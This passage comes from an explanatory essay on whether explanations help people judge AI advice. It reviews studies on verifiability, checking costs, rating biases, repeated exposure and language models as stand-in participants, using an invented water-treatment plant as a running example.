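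Another option, which needs no display, is to combine judgements that the person and the AI make independently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared this method with AI advice that came with explanations and found it more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve on the advice alone, while the independent method raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. The independent method did worse in some comparisons on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone scored 51.1%, barely above chance. A recruit judging a first flood might do no better, so a plant should not assume that combining independent judgements will help either.

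### Can the operator check the answer?

Explanations rarely help people make better decisions. Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that this is because an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets the person verify the AI's answer. If an AI claims that a maze has a way out and draws the path, anyone can check whether the path crosses a wall. But when an AI highlights the words that made it classify a film review as positive, the reader learns what influenced the AI and still has to judge the review.

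Fok and Weld tabulate 29 experimental tasks. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together beat either one alone. In the other 24, the combination did so only three times, and each time it did just as well without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as verifiable after the results were known. They also think an explanation can help partially, and expect that a path drawn 90% of the way to a maze's exit would still save effort.

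In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) similarly want to replace after-the-fact explanations with expert testing of an AI's outputs against established knowledge and real outcomes.

In the flood at the invented plant, no display can let the operator verify KEEP at 90 NTU, because the evidence does not exist yet. Cases A, B and C are accurate records of KEEP working, but if KEEP fails this time, they are what Fok and Weld would call plausible but wrong reasons. The operator can still verify the warning that KEEP has no support. A laboratory test of today's water is the equivalent of the path through the maze.

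If a study makes participants choose between KEEP and SWITCH, a display that prompts them to test the water gets no credit for doing so. Researchers should also offer holding as a choice and score each decision using the losses that the plant's managers have already assigned.

Scoring by outcome alone can also count reasonable caution as a mistake. Fok and Weld distinguish *outcome-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the suggestion turned out to be right, from *strategy-graded* reliance, which is appropriate if the person had reason to expect the AI to do better than they would. For example, photographers normally trust a camera's automatic exposure but override it in snow, where they know it errs. An operator who held a KEEP suggestion for a test and then learned that it was right under-relied by the first standard but not by the second. On a far input, the operator may have no knowledge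 of when the AI errs, and then neither standard can guide the decision. Researchers can still compare average costs over many far inputs.

### The cost of checking

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) offers the strongest reply to pessimists about explanations. It argues that people who accept wrong answers often choose not to check them because the effort seems greater than the benefit. In five studies with 731 people, participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time.

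Highlighting the AI's path reduced over-reliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares, which were hard to solve unaided but had a highlighted path that was easy to follow. It did not measurably reduce over-reliance on mazes of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Written directions ("left, up, right") took more effort to follow than the highlighted path and were no better than no explanation. Over-reliance also fell when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent.

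In one version, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and over-reliance fell to zero. Only 15 people saw this version, but the result suggests that people rarely accept an answer they can see is wrong.

The researchers had arranged for every wrong answer to come with a path through a wall, so every error could be found. When an input is far from any past case, a wrong suggestion may have no such visible sign. The plant's display could mark where the suggestion leaves the recorded range, which would make the gap as easy to see as the blue path. Unlike a path through a wall, though, crossing 40 NTU doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, only that the records have run out. To make KEEP itself easier to check, the plant would do better to spend money on a faster laboratory test than on a better chart. The experiment with bonuses also suggests giving operators time to check and not penalising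 them for the delay.

Some displays can be ruled out before testing. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) proposes working out how much an explanation could add to what people already know. Its reanalysis of two earlier experiments found that explanations had helped people detect deceptive text but had done little for people judging whether a text was positive or negative, where the explanations contained hardly any information that people lacked. It suggests first running a pilot without explanations to find out what people miss. If operators in such a pilot already knew that the records stop at 40 NTU but did not know the state of the filters, the plant should display the state of the filters.

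### Ratings, novices and single sessions

Many researchers never measure whether explanations improve decisions. *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that even researchers who involved people often asked them only whether they thought something was explainable, or compared the new method with an obviously worse one.

People can give higher ratings to explanations that help them less. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) had people judge the fat content of meals from photographs with a simulated AI. Some explanations showed similar meals and others listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. People caught more of the AI's errors when they saw similar meals, but they preferred and trusted the ingredient lists more. When the task was instead to predict what the AI would decide, people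 preferred the similar meals. If the plant had relied on a prediction task like this, it would have misjudged which display operators would prefer at work. If it had chosen the display they preferred at work, it would have chosen the one that helped them catch fewer errors.

The choice of participants can also make test results misleading. Because most studies recruit novices, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) recommends repeating them with other groups. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, so novices may be an acceptable substitute for experts on average. They are probably a poor substitute when the input is far from any past case, where experience like the veteran's can matter most. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) tested both groups, but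 the experts diagnosed skin disease while the lay participants played Blackjack, so the task could explain any difference between them. A plant should test veterans and recruits on the same floods and ask each person whether they have seen similar water before.

A single session misses whatever happens later. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes as they keep using a system. They propose measuring three effects besides the overall one:

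- **Immediate:** what the display does for someone seeing it for the first time.
- **Habituation:** how much that changes for someone who has used it all along.
- **Skilling:** how well people decide when the display is taken away, compared with people who never had it.

The overall effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. Suppose the plant's warnings raised accuracy on far inputs by 8 percentage points at first, and months of false alarms then lowered it by 11. A one-day test would measure only the 8-point gain, but operators would end up 3 points less accurate on those inputs than without warnings.

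To separate these effects, Wang and Baiocchi would show the display to some operators throughout and to others never, and have the rest start or stop using it on staggered dates. With five periods, this takes at least ten operators, one for each schedule, and many more for a precise answer. The common shortcut of showing the display on a random half of each operator's decisions can bias the result, because someone who sees half the warnings tires of them more slowly than someone who sees them all, and earlier warnings can affect the decisions made without one.

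### Language models as stand-in participants

Recruiting hundreds of operators is expensive, so some researchers have tried language models instead. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) gave 14 models adapted versions of five human studies and checked whether the models ranked the explanations in the same order as people had. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse, averaged 0.65 over all five studies and 0.67 for the one on reliance.

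That reliance study used the income task described earlier, in which people did best with past cases. It had only three conditions to rank, and three items in random order give a positive correlation half the time, so a positive result from one model is weak evidence. All 14 models had positive correlations, but for six of them the uncertainty range extended below zero. The researchers left the companion task, guessing professions, out of their main results because the models did so well without help that explanations could make little difference. The same could happen at the plant if the model knows a lot about water treatment, which would make it a poor substitute for a recruit.

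Wang and Hu (2026) got a more discouraging result in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* They used a study by Zhou and colleagues in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. In the more careful of their two procedures, the best model's rates of reliance differed from people's by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points. Repeating the study with people would give an expected error of about 3.5 points, and assuming no difference between subjects gave 4.6.

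The two papers conflict less than they seem to, because Kenny and colleagues compared rankings and Wang and Hu mainly compared sizes. One of Wang and Hu's models ranked the 15 rates of reliance much as people had (a correlation of 0.87) but got their sizes badly wrong. Wang and Hu also used only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models might do better.

Knowing the size of an effect is essential for far inputs, and an error of 8.3 points is nearly as large as the 10-point drop that the invented plant needs to detect. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, add that small wording changes that alter the meaning can make models and people respond differently. They advise checking models against people for every new application, so a flood warning would still need a human test. Kenny and colleagues themselves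 present their method as a complement to user testing. A plant could reasonably use models to find confusing sentences in ten draft warnings, then test the best two with its operators.
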